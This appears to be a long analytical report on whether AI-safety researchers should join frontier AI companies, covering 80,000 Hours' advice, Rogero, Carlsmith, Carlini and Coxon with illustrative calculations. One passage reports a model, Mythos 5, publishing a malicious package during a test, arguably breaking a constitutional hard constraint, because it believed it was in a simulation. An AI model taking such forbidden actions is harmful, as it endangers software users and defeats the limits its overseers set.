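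80,000 Hours has also become more confrontational. The review tells employees to spend nearly all their time doing their jobs well and to pick their battles. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, wants staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out, because companies are afraid of losing the people they need. For example, he urges Anthropic's staff to oppose a federal bill that the company had been circulating privately. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to stop a company from training a dangerous model, and any order would expire after 45 days. Another autumn post, in 80,000 Hours' *Archive*, tells staff at AI companies to move immediately if their current project isn't their best chance to delay self-improving AI or make it less dangerous.

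### What eleven experts advised

Before writing the review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that also advances capabilities. Eleven answered anonymously. Roughly five were fairly open to it, three were opposed, and three were in between. All replied before the events that made 80,000 Hours more cautious.

One of the most favourable experts pointed out that one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to a field of about 6,000 conference authors. This argument also assumes that companies already spend so many billions on capabilities that a few worried newcomers make little difference, and that bringing AI slightly sooner harms safety little compared with the benefit of having more people in good positions when the dangerous period arrives. The expert adds that large companies and funders can't use this argument to excuse themselves,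 because their contributions are much bigger than 1/6,000.

80,000 Hours quotes this argument in the review but is wary of it, because people could use similar reasoning to justify unethical behaviour. It would prefer that people build their skills elsewhere. It doesn't rule the argument out, though, because almost any plan to do good causes some harm.

Another expert who was open to these jobs thought that, on a wide range of views, a junior employee's training does more good than her work does harm. The same expert opposed senior jobs, such as fundraising or publicity that creates hype, that powerfully boost a developer and teach little that a safety project could use. This advice makes sense if the benefit of a job is mostly what a person learns rather than the influence that comes with seniority, because a senior fundraiser has less left to learn and does more for the company.

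The opponents didn't think learning could make up for lost time. One of them used an example in which a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it, and humanity survives for 5 years after AGI is invented. If the work divides evenly, those last 5 years are enough for half of it. The other half has to come first, and at the slower rate it takes

0.5 × 20 = 10 years.

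If AGI is less than ten years away, every year of acceleration means a year of necessary work won't get done. Someone who replies that researchers can't make progress without better models is in effect claiming that the 20 should be much larger.

Another opponent objected more to spreading capabilities work than to doing it. This expert considered it unacceptable to publish advances, release models openly or make AI look profitable while nobody has a plan for survival, but thought a job at a company that does none of these things might be all right. Two others also thought secrecy made capabilities work less harmful. An applicant who accepts this should give as much weight to what would happen to her results as to what she would be researching.

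The most unusual answer came from an expert who thought the outcome would depend mainly on whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI could trust each other enough to agree on rules. In this expert's view, a capabilities job at one of them would be justified if the employee could honestly reduce her employer's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it by one percentage point. Ten points would be more than enough, though a tenth of a point might be too little. In Askell and colleagues' model of cooperation, this kind of trust makes careful behaviour more likely. But hardly anyone could tell whether she had shifted an executive's estimate by one point, and the expert advises people who can't judge such things to stay out of capabilities research.

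Several of the eleven experts worried that working at a frontier AI developer could change how a person thinks about risk. One said that people at these companies tend to have, or to develop, the view that alignment will be fairly easy. Another described someone who joins to learn, makes friends there, comes to admire the systems, and ends up dismissing the risk "without ever encountering an argument" that would have persuaded them at the start. That expert would recommend taking a capabilities job to learn only to people who keep up with friends who are worried about the risk and continue to read about it.

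### Whether someone else would do it

80,000 Hours isn't convinced by the argument that a person can take a job she has doubts about because hundreds of others applied and the work will get done anyway. The company chose her, which is some evidence that she would do the work better than the next candidate, and that is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies can't find enough good people, so more work gets done when one more person accepts.

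The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* goes further and calls good AI researchers "nearly irreplaceable". The post is mostly about dozens of researchers leaving together, and a company could replace one much more easily. But even a single replacement usually comes from another AI job, which somebody then has to fill. If there are too few researchers overall, some work goes undone.

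Even when replaceability is high, it does less than people hope. Let *b* be the good done in a job, *h* the harm, and *r* the share of the work that would have happened without her. If a replacement would have done the same mixture of good and harm, her marginal effect is

(1 − *r*) × (*b* − *h*).

Replaceability brings this number closer to zero but can't change its sign. Suppose *b* is 10, *h* is 12 and *r* is 90%. Her effect is −0.2 instead of −2, so the job still does harm. If she discounts the harm by 90% but counts the good in full, she gets 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 and concludes that the job does a lot of good. A safety researcher who says that her employer would have built the model anyway, and also that her safety work is vital, could be making this mistake unless she has also asked who would have done the safety work in her place.

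She may have a good answer, because 80,000 Hours says some of the risk-reducing jobs are very hard to fill. A job that would otherwise stay empty has an *r* close to zero, so she can take nearly full credit for its benefits, but also has to take nearly full responsibility for its side effects.

The argument works better when the replacement would be different. If the other candidate would do the same harm of 12 but only 4 of the good, accepting the job improves the result by 6, even though the job is harmful overall. George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, was in this position. The argument requires the applicant to be better than her replacement at the beneficial part of the work and no better at the harmful part. Someone who has won a competitive job would not usually believe this about herself. 80,000 Hours adds that anyone who thinks the work is harmful has a strong common-sense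 moral reason not to do it, even if someone else would.

### The case for always refusing

In Silicon Forward's *Why Joe Rogero Says No to Frontier AI Labs* (11 June 2025), Joe Rogero, a researcher at MIRI, says he always answers no when software engineers ask him whether they should work at a frontier AI company.

His reason is that the companies mainly speed up progress towards superhuman AI, and none has a workable plan for aligning it. He expects safety work itself to add to that progress, by making the next model more useful or giving the company an excuse to build it, while the hard problems stay unsolved. He doesn't expect the companies to force safety researchers into capabilities work, and he credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with some important research. But far more people are working to make AI stronger, and they will use whatever they can from the safety teams.

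Rogero also thinks the pressure to keep advancing affects what employees think and say. To change a company's direction, a newcomer would have to gain influence, keep her own views while doing so, persuade the company to act against its financial interests, and then survive the backlash. He thinks safety-minded people at OpenAI have already tried this and failed.

If an employee discovers something important, her contract may stop her from taking it elsewhere. This is a serious drawback when companies are racing each other, because a safety technique does much more good if every competitor can use it. A company that keeps the technique to itself may just use it to develop AI faster.

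Some people plan to stay at a frontier AI developer so that they can raise the alarm. Rogero is sympathetic but expects companies to restrict the most alarming information to senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, so she may wait too long for proof that outsiders will understand. He also doubts that people need these jobs for the experience, since anyone good enough to get one can probably do good research already.

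Rogero's test for a developer is whether it could notice that its safety efforts were failing and stop until it understood more. In 2025 he thought every major company would fail. Since then, OpenAI has withheld a finished model and Anthropic has thrown away training it considered faulty, so it would be too strong to say that developers never stop. But these companies stopped for days or weeks to fix particular faults. None has stopped because it lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence, which is the kind of stop Rogero means.

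Rogero's argument is weakest where it moves from "no workable plan" to "one more researcher won't help", because a company without a plan has a greater need for people who might think of one. A reader made roughly this point in reply, adding that somebody inside has to turn outside research into something the company uses. Rogero answered that if outsiders produced a complete manual for alignment, the capabilities staff could probably follow it. That seems optimistic, because Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, a much easier problem, needed years of work by people who already knew the product.

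### When a small safety gain is enough

Another reader accused Rogero of being fatalistic about companies but not about anyone else. If a developer has even a 20% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, a researcher who raises it to 20.01% saves 800,000 lives in expectation, given a world population of eight billion.

A third reader replied that the same job might reduce somebody else's chances. Suppose that nonprofit researchers, given enough time, would solve alignment with 80% probability. On this reader's figures, the new employee does net harm if her work speeds up AI enough to lower that probability by more than 0.0025 points. The reader didn't show the calculation, but the figure follows if one success is enough and the two chances are independent. The employee's 0.01 points matter only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, and the nonprofits' loss matters in the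 80% of cases where the developer fails:

0.2 × 0.01 = 0.8 × 0.0025.

The result depends heavily on the nonprofits' 80% chance. If that were also 20%, the employee could lower that chance by up to 0.01 points before doing net harm, four times as much. The reader who defended joining thought successful alignment would look like ordinary machine-learning research, which companies are good at. The other reader doubted this and thought the companies were only pretending to try. Each side can also suspect the other of believing what is convenient, since people who join get a lucrative job at a famous company and people who don't join avoid a very competitive industry.

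A simpler calculation leaves out the nonprofits. Let *R* be the number of percentage points by which her work lowers the risk of catastrophe, *t* the number of days by which it brings dangerous AI closer, and *k* the points of risk that each day adds. Joining lowers the risk only if

*R* > *t* × *k*.

Suppose she stays for five years and *R* is 0.01, the hopeful reader's value. For *t*, suppose she speeds up the field as much as the average member of a group of 6,000, which comes to 5 × 365 ÷ 6,000, or about 0.3 days. For *k*, suppose each day adds 0.003 points, so a year adds slightly more than one. These numbers and the changes to them below are illustrative.

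| What she assumes | *R* | *t* | *k* | Effect of joining on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting figures | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 | Falls by 0.0091 |
| Each day is ten times as dangerous | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.03 | Falls by 0.001 |
| Everyone copies her technique, which saves the field five days | 0.01 | 5 | 0.003 | Rises by 0.005 |
| Her research hardly helps | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.003 | Rises by 0.0004 |
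| Her research hardly helps, but earlier AI is no more dangerous | 0.0005 | 5 | 0 | Falls by 0.0005 |

To reverse the result in the first row, any one of the three inputs would have to change about elevenfold. Such a change would be large for *k*, since each year of acceleration would then have to add about 12 points of risk. It is possible for *t* if she is exceptional, or if her alignment technique also makes a much better product. It is most plausible for *R*, which could be a hundred times smaller than she hopes, or zero. If a thousand researchers each lowered the risk by 0.01 points, the total reduction would be ten points, and there is no evidence yet that safety research is going that well.

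So for most safety researchers, whether joining raises or lowers the risk depends on *R*, which is also what Rogero and his critics disagree about most. If a safety researcher's work has almost no chance of helping, even a few hours of acceleration outweigh it. For someone in capabilities research, *R* is close to zero, so joining raises the risk whenever *k* is positive. The 80,000 Hours rule gives the same answer without the arithmetic. The exception is someone who thinks *k* is zero or negative, perhaps because slower progress now would lead to a more dangerous jump later.

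### Working outside the companies

The calculation compares joining with doing nothing, but most people who could get these jobs could also do safety work elsewhere. Suppose an outside job would not speed up the field. On the starting figures, she should take it if she could achieve more than 0.0091 points there, or 91% of what she would achieve inside. Joining is better only if working at the company would make her at least about 10% more effective. If her work inside would speed up the field by three days, an outside job would be better even if she achieved only a tenth as much there.

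A company might well make her more than 10% more effective. According to 80,000 Hours, companies offer stronger models, more computing power, better tools, more information and stronger colleagues. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by someone about to join a developer's safety team, adds that insiders learn how developers actually design and release models, which helps them predict what will happen and choose what to work on. Outsiders have a harder time getting this knowledge than getting computing power, which a donor can buy.

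Some work is better done by people the company doesn't employ. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, one of the two nonprofits that later described weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face. If he is right, another researcher inside one company does little about that competition, while an evaluator that can report on several companies might change what all of them have to do.

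The main alternatives 80,000 Hours suggests are government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, think tanks such as RAND, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and university groups. It notes that governments struggle to recruit because they pay less. That is a reason to consider working for them, since if a good candidate declines, they are less likely to find someone equally good. Rogero recommends many of the same organisations but thinks the most urgent need is for people who can prepare policies for when governments are ready to act.

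Career advice can draw too many people into AI companies. A commenter under *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a video channel announcement, argues that 80,000 Hours gave the most ethically motivated people permission to choose companies over low-paid, insecure academic jobs. The commenter thinks this weakened universities as independent critics of the industry and advisers to governments, and wants 80,000 Hours to mark company jobs as high-risk when it advertises them. The label would be easy to add and would make the advice more consistent with the review, which tells readers to avoid most of those jobs.

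People without research skills have more options outside frontier developers than they may expect. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* says that safety organisations need people who can run events, manage staff, write for the public or deal with government. An operations manager at a frontier developer mostly speeds up the developer's work, but could speed up evaluations by working at an evaluator instead.

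One of the anonymous experts would be most excited by an alignment researcher who spends some years inside a company and some outside, because each gives a useful perspective. But 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of someone who has worked for a developer, especially if she still owns shares in it. Before accepting a job at a developer, anyone who hopes to move to an evaluator later should find out when she could sell her shares and whether the evaluator would require her to.

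## Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, where he eventually led a team that investigated how advanced AI might change or destroy the world. He left for Anthropic in November 2025. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, much of which is about why someone might refuse to work at Anthropic.

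Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic could well be the company that causes it. He doesn't believe that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which was to get lucky or get AIs to solve the problem. Luck would mean that controlling superintelligent systems doesn't require major scientific advances in a short time. Otherwise, weaker AIs would have to make those advances very quickly, while people struggled to check their work and some of the AIs might be working against them. Nobody could rely on trial and error, because there might be no chance to try again after the first serious failure. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company attempt this.

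He joined anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He wasn't confident, but he thought it plausible enough to be worth finding out. He could consistently believe the technology is dangerous and still join, because the decision depends on how much one philosopher can do about the danger from inside Anthropic. But nearly all the strong arguments in his essay are about the danger itself rather than how much he could help.

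### Why work on a constitution

Carlsmith's job is to help write Claude's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants from the model. He raises the main objection to this work himself, which is that most of the danger probably comes from AIs that disobey their instructions, and better instructions do nothing about those AIs. It is harder to build an AI that follows a rule against taking over the world than to write the rule.

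He gives this objection some weight, but he thinks an AI could also cause a catastrophe while obeying, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. The wording may affect how well training for obedience works, and it also matters for other dangers, such as people who want to use AI to seize power. He also expects some of the risk to come from unclear cases between plain obedience and flagrant disobedience.

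One of those cases may already have happened. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes a panel with Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, who conceded that Claude doesn't always follow the constitution. One example was the malicious package that Mythos 5 published during a test, which arguably broke one of the constitution's "hard constraints". Although the rule existed and the model broke it, this doesn't clearly support the objection, because Mythos 5 wrongly believed that it was in a simulation. A rule against real attacks doesn't settle what a model should do when it doubts that its surroundings are real, and a better constitution could at least address that.

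### His seven objections

Carlsmith considers seven objections to joining a company like Anthropic. He argues against two, accepts one as a drawback, and tries to limit the damage from the other four.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does net good, though he acknowledges that it might do net harm by intensifying the race and bringing dangerous AI sooner. His reason is that a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders can't. It can share alignment research on the newest models, show the public how badly those models can behave, support regulation, and switch to automated safety research at the right time. But he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do any of these if it would seriously hurt the company's business. This is a larger concession than he suggests, because calling for a pause or giving up product work at the critical moment would be among the most valuable things Anthropic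 could do and among the most expensive.

Another objection is that people should work on capability restraint, Carlsmith's term for limiting or halting frontier AI development, from outside the companies, which have strong reasons to resist it. Carlsmith replies that somebody also has to learn how to make AI safe, or there would be little to do with the time a halt provides. He adds that companies can promote restraint themselves, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger. That again depends on Anthropic doing something that might seriously harm its own interests.

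Carlsmith says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on the objection that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI. They may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise the company, and if it goes wrong, they will all be working there. His reason for joining anyway is that the constitution job suits him better than a similar one elsewhere would. That reason wouldn't apply to many safety researchers, since other organisations do research similar to theirs.

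Carlsmith negotiated terms to protect his freedom to speak before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve what he writes about his own work there. He can publish anything else, including on AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated. He still expects social pressure, confidential information and lack of time to restrict him somewhat.

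Carlsmith's views could also drift towards those of his colleagues. He had already published most of his opinions, so later ones can be compared with them, and he plans to keep talking to people who disagree. But he won't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views because of what he learns, since he sees no strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions. That seems fair, though someone whose views had drifted for bad reasons would say the same.

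Carlsmith intends to live so that he will be financially comfortable if he resigns or if Anthropic's shares lose their value. He admits that some risk of bias remains.

People may take Carlsmith's decision as an endorsement of Anthropic, and he says it partly is one, because he feels better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors. To limit the effect, he lists disagreements. He believes he is much more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, he would probably push harder for regulation, and he briefly criticises the company over several past controversies. He also won't feel obliged to defend it, or to speak out every time he disagrees with it. This works for people who read the essay, but many more will hear only that a philosopher known for warning about AI has joined Anthropic.

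### Doing good at a harmful company

Carlsmith's most important reply to the first objection is that his working at Anthropic could be right even if the company does net harm. Whether it is right depends on three tests, and passing one doesn't mean passing the others.

The consequentialist test compares the good an employee does with how much she strengthens everything else the company does. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and an ordinary employee is responsible for one part in 5,000 of that, or 0.0004 points. A safety researcher there does good on balance if her work lowers the risk by more than that. Carlsmith adds that she should adjust for her biases and for old rules of thumb, which presumably include the one against joining harmful organisations. She should also remember that the company's harm must come from someone's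 work, so its employees can't all be exceptions.

The deontological test is whether someone may take part at all, even if the results are good. Here Carlsmith relies on intuition and gives little argument. It seems to him that people he knows who do safety work are acting rightly, including Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who lead alignment teams at Anthropic, and others at companies he considers worse. If that intuition is reliable, the fact that a company does net harm isn't enough to show that nobody should work there.

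Carlsmith's reasoning is valid, but intuitions about people one knows and is about to work with aren't the most trustworthy kind, and the case is stronger without them. Anyone who accepts that a security engineer may guard a reckless company's model weights has given up the general rule against working for such a company. They can still object to alignment research because it also improves the product, but that objection is to the kind of work rather than the employer.

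The decision-theoretic test is about policies. Besides the correlation between people who reason alike, Carlsmith mentions the idea that she should follow the rule she would have adopted before she knew her own situation, including the fact that she would be the one with the job offer. Suppose the rule is "join a harmful company if your own work there seems good". Suppose also that everyone who applies it correctly does one unit of good, and everyone who applies it wrongly does two units of harm. If *p* is the share who judge correctly, the rule does good only when

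*p* > 2 × (1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* > 2/3.

Carlsmith may be an unusually good judge of his own impact, but the result depends on how well everyone who finds his reasoning attractive judges theirs. He doesn't try to settle this, and claims only that joining is right for at least some of the people he knows.

### Whether Anthropic should quit the race

Carlsmith doesn't think Anthropic should simply shut down, since others may build superintelligence anyway. The most interesting argument for shutting down also comes from decision theory.

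In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. A player who can't make the other keep a promise therefore seems to have no reason to cooperate. But if the other player is an exact copy who reasons in the same way, the two will make the same choice, and they do better if they both cooperate. If the people who run AI companies are similar enough, Anthropic should stop, because that is what it wants all of them to do.

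Carlsmith answers in a footnote that some current and potential developers say things suggesting they would go ahead whatever others did, and would reject even a joint agreement to stop. Their decisions don't depend on the kind of reasoning Anthropic uses, so Anthropic can't influence them by choosing well.

This defeats the claim that quitting would end the race, but quitting could still take more than one company out of it. Suppose one of Anthropic's three rivals reasons as Anthropic does and the other two don't. Anthropic is then in effect deciding for two of the four companies. Decision theory can't determine whether the remaining two would be more careful if half the companies quit.

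Rivals would continue if Anthropic left, but this shows only that some danger would remain. Staying is better only if the danger is lower with Anthropic than without it, and Carlsmith is less sure of this judgement about net effect than he would like to be. He needs that judgement to defend the company's place in the race, though not to defend his own job.

Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out and turn to advocacy, or to alignment research that it shares freely. He wishes he were more confident that it would. His essay doesn't specify the conditions, and readers asked about them. One reader pointed to Holden Karnofsky's answer to a similar question, in which he spoke only for himself. Karnofsky would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell what it wanted, his decision would depend on whether stopping would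 persuade governments and other companies or just be dismissed. An employee waiting for her company to reach that point could wait a long time, because a company can nearly always doubt that others will listen.

### The race as a stag hunt

Four months after he joined, Carlsmith argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two countries, one of which believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has a strong reason to rush too, since it considers its own victory both safer and more desirable than its rival's.

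If the rival is waiting, the answer can change. Count extinction as 0 and survival in a world led by one's own country as 1, and let *m* be the value of the more balanced world that follows if both wait. Rushing is worth 0.5 × 1, and waiting is worth 0.9 × *m*, so the country should wait if

*m* > 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56.

The probabilities are Carlsmith's, but the values were added for this report. A country that considers the balanced world at least 56% as good as its own supremacy should therefore wait if its rival does. If the rival sees things the same way, the situation is stable whether both countries wait or both rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together, but who will each hunt a hare alone if they expect the other to.

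In a stag hunt, the players' expectations can decide the result, so a country that assumes its rival will cheat may cause the race it fears. Carlsmith doesn't claim that the real situation is this hopeful. A player who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush regardless, and wouldn't even want an agreement. The same kind of player makes it futile for Anthropic to set an example and prevents the stag hunt from ending in voluntary cooperation, so somebody would have to restrain that player by law or by force.

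### How long a pause could last

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such laws within one country. A developer would have to show a neutral body that its next model was safe, and going ahead without approval would be illegal, as it is for an aircraft manufacturer. The inspectors wouldn't build AI themselves, so development needn't all happen in one place.

Between hostile countries it is harder. Advanced chips come from a few companies and fill large buildings, so inspectors can count them. Better algorithms are much easier to hide. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader pauses and a secret project has a fraction *x* of its computing power, the project catches up after

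8 × log₂(1 ÷ *x*) months.

A project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take about 27 months to catch up, and one with a hundredth would take about 53. The time it takes for better algorithms to halve the computing power needed could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth could take between 17 and 47 months. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a real pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. AI that does research could speed up that progress.

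Approving new models would also be difficult, because inspectors would need to see how an American model works to judge whether it is safe, and some of them might be reporting to China. The only easy solutions Carlsmith sees are to share the secrets openly, which the leading country's security services would hate, or to approve no new models.

Delay also does harm. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would end these deaths, another year of delay is good for people now alive only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would set a lower threshold of around 0.1 points, Carlsmith's rough figure for the yearly risk of other existential disasters. He thinks the first few years of a pause would easily meet either threshold. Later years might not, so he disagrees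 with people who would continue a pause until someone had practically proved that AI was safe.

He concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades. This conclusion answers the second objection better than anything in his 2025 essay. If a pause could last fifty years, safety researchers might do best to campaign for it and leave alignment to their successors. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent first, which Carlsmith expects would take more than a decade if done by enhancing biological brains. A pause of only three or four years helps only if researchers know how to use it, and for that some of them need to have been working on frontier models already.

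### Whether outsiders could tell if his safeguards failed

The freedom to publish is the easiest safeguard to check, and Carlsmith can evidently disagree with his employer in public. Since joining, he has posted the essay on restraint, another on AIs that do philosophy, and transcripts of two talks, one of them about writing AI constitutions. In the essay on restraint, he says he worries about plans that rely on one country or coalition using AI to gain military dominance, "even a democratic one". This worry clearly applies to a strategy he describes there, which Amodei, his chief executive, proposed in 2024. In July 2026 he also signed an employees' statement about pacing AI development, according to a copy of the signatures that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*.

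He has also published less. He posted four pieces on his blog in the eight weeks or so before he started, and four more between then and the end of July, none of them after 9 April. He had predicted that he would be busy, and he was finishing a series of essays when he joined, so the drop doesn't mean that anyone silenced him. But outsiders can't tell whether he has started to censor himself. They could most use his independent opinion on the constitution, and Anthropic has to approve what he says about it.

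Outsiders can't check whether Carlsmith could comfortably afford to leave Anthropic. He could show it by giving away his shares or publishing his finances, but few people would do that for strangers.

His grounds for leaving are the weakest safeguard. He would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wants to do. He would also leave if he decided that joining had been a mistake or, most likely in his view, that he could do better work elsewhere. He sets no dates or thresholds, and each condition depends on his own judgement, which the job might distort. He could have named in advance some actions by Anthropic that would count against staying. Less than four months after the essay appeared, the company gave up its promise to pause. He may have considered that a good decision, but readers can't tell from the essay whether it should have counted against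 staying.

Carlsmith could still publish a review of his decision. Another safety researcher, who moved to Anthropic from Redwood Research, did this after a year. He called his own output relatively low, blamed his choice of projects, and said he had most underestimated how much access to the company's data would help. Such a review can't rule out bias, but it gives outsiders claims to test.

### What his critics said

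One reader thought the essay amounted to "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused Carlsmith of straining to defend something he knew was wrong. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections and answers differently, which is probably right. Most of what he concedes is about the technology and the industry, and someone can believe all of it and still think a particular job reduces the danger.

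The same critic made a better point, that Carlsmith compares working at Anthropic with not working there and hardly mentions working against it. The critic thought Carlsmith could achieve a great deal as a lobbyist, diplomat or public advocate for an international treaty. Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and that he won't explain his thinking on that. He may have private reasons for this, but his account leaves out the comparison that matters most, and other researchers can't copy his reasoning without it.

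A more sympathetic reader hoped that Carlsmith would help outsiders judge how much to trust Anthropic. Another suggested that employees who share his beliefs should ask the company's policy staff whether they agree, and why those beliefs don't guide its lobbying. Employees can ask without resigning, but outsiders learn little unless somebody reports the answer.

The most practical criticism was about his Anthropic shares. A reader argued that someone who evaluates Claude's constitution shouldn't stand to lose a huge sum if he finds that further training or release would be unsafe. Ideally he would sell his other AI investments too, but the Anthropic shares matter more because an employee has far more influence over his employer than over other companies.

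Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. It could bias his judgement or make what was best for him differ from what was best for the world. Refusing the shares would remove much of it, but the sum was large enough that he didn't want to turn it down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also mentioned security, the freedom to fund his own projects, helping his family and perhaps having children. He planned to accept the shares for now and give them up later if his role or the situation changed.

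The reply is unusually honest, since he could have mentioned only the donations. The plan's flaw is that the conflict matters most when his influence is large and the shares are valuable, which is also when giving them up will be hardest. Anthropic's stock market value has since passed a trillion dollars. Another commenter thought it more important for Carlsmith to refuse the shares than for most employees, because other people might one day need to trust his independence. That seems right for someone whose main contribution is his judgement. One argument for keeping the shares is that colleagues may listen more to someone who would share the loss he asks them to accept.

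### Carlini's one-year trial

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, joined Anthropic eight months before Carlsmith published his essay. He had spent seven years at Google and no longer thought that Google DeepMind's leaders supported the research he wanted to do. Getting permission to publish had become so difficult that he managed it only by pushing hard for it. In his blog post *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) says he chose between Anthropic and starting a security nonprofit, and briefly considered becoming a professor.

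He gives three reasons for his choice. A company that trains large models would let him influence their design before release. He is better at doing technical work than supervising it. The decision was also easy to reverse. If Anthropic turned out to be terrible, he could leave after two months and nobody else would be worse off, whereas a nonprofit or university would need him for at least two or three years. He committed to one year.

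Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from founders to junior researchers, and came away fairly confident that the company would let him publish security research. He admits that he received special treatment and doesn't know whether others would get the same assurances. He also advises never trusting a company completely, and he doesn't try to show that Anthropic does more good than harm.

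Being able to leave is worth a lot if a person will notice that she should. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a job does 10 units of good a year and a 60% chance that it does 10 units of harm. Someone who commits herself for three years should expect to do

0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 30 = −6.

If she can tell after two months whether the job is harmful, and leaves if it is, the harm in that case is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 units, and the total becomes 12 − 1 = 11. If the job changes her so that she recognises the harm only half the time, the total falls to about 2.5. The numbers are made up, but they show how the same job offer can go from bad to good depending on whether she keeps her judgement. Leaving also gets harder as she makes friends and her shares vest, so it is easiest in the first few months, when she knows least about the job. And leaving doesn't undo what she has already helped the company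 build.

Carlini's fixed term deals with part of this, because he has to decide again when it ends, whereas Carlsmith will stay unless something makes him reconsider. In March 2025, Carlini didn't expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, but he also wrote that he should probably rethink the whole decision if it looked possible a year later. He was still at Anthropic in April 2026.

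## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the employees' call for a slowdown

Carlini joined Anthropic knowing he could leave after two months if the company turned out to be terrible. Jacob Coxon didn't think it was terrible, but he left after about four months. He had moved there from OpenAI in May 2026 because he believed Anthropic was more open about AI safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September.

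Coxon was 27, a Cambridge-trained mathematician whom a former colleague called a "normal researcher". He first planned to leave without announcing it, but later decided that an announcement might do some good. Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he didn't expect his resignation to slow the race by itself. His announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day.

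### What Coxon objected to

IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes much of what Coxon wrote. He expected AI systems to soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power, and he said the people building them sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told CNN that current models can't cause extinction. He fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can supervise them.

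He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed what is at stake. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understand it well but are trying to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

Coxon claims that neither company acts responsibly, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts sincere. He thinks no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments step in or all the companies slow down together. On this view, Anthropic could follow all its own safety rules and still act irresponsibly, because a private company shouldn't decide alone whether to build such AI.

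He also expects competitive pressure to weaken the rules. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills. He gave no example from Anthropic, but a plausible one is the training environments it produced too fast to check. A lapse like this can happen without anyone deciding to compromise safety.

Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* includes a Turkish translation of the thread in which he described his alternative. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it more realistic for American developers to agree on a pace. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a sacrifice as great as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

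### Why pretraining is different

Coxon's decision is easier to defend because of the job he had. Much pretraining research looks for ways to get a more capable model from the same computing power. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the usual measure to investors before the company's stock market listing, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026). If researchers find a "compute multiplier" of 4, the company can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. Multipliers compound, so two improvements of this size give

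4 × 4 = 16.

The company can then spend what it saves on a larger model, and in a race it probably will.

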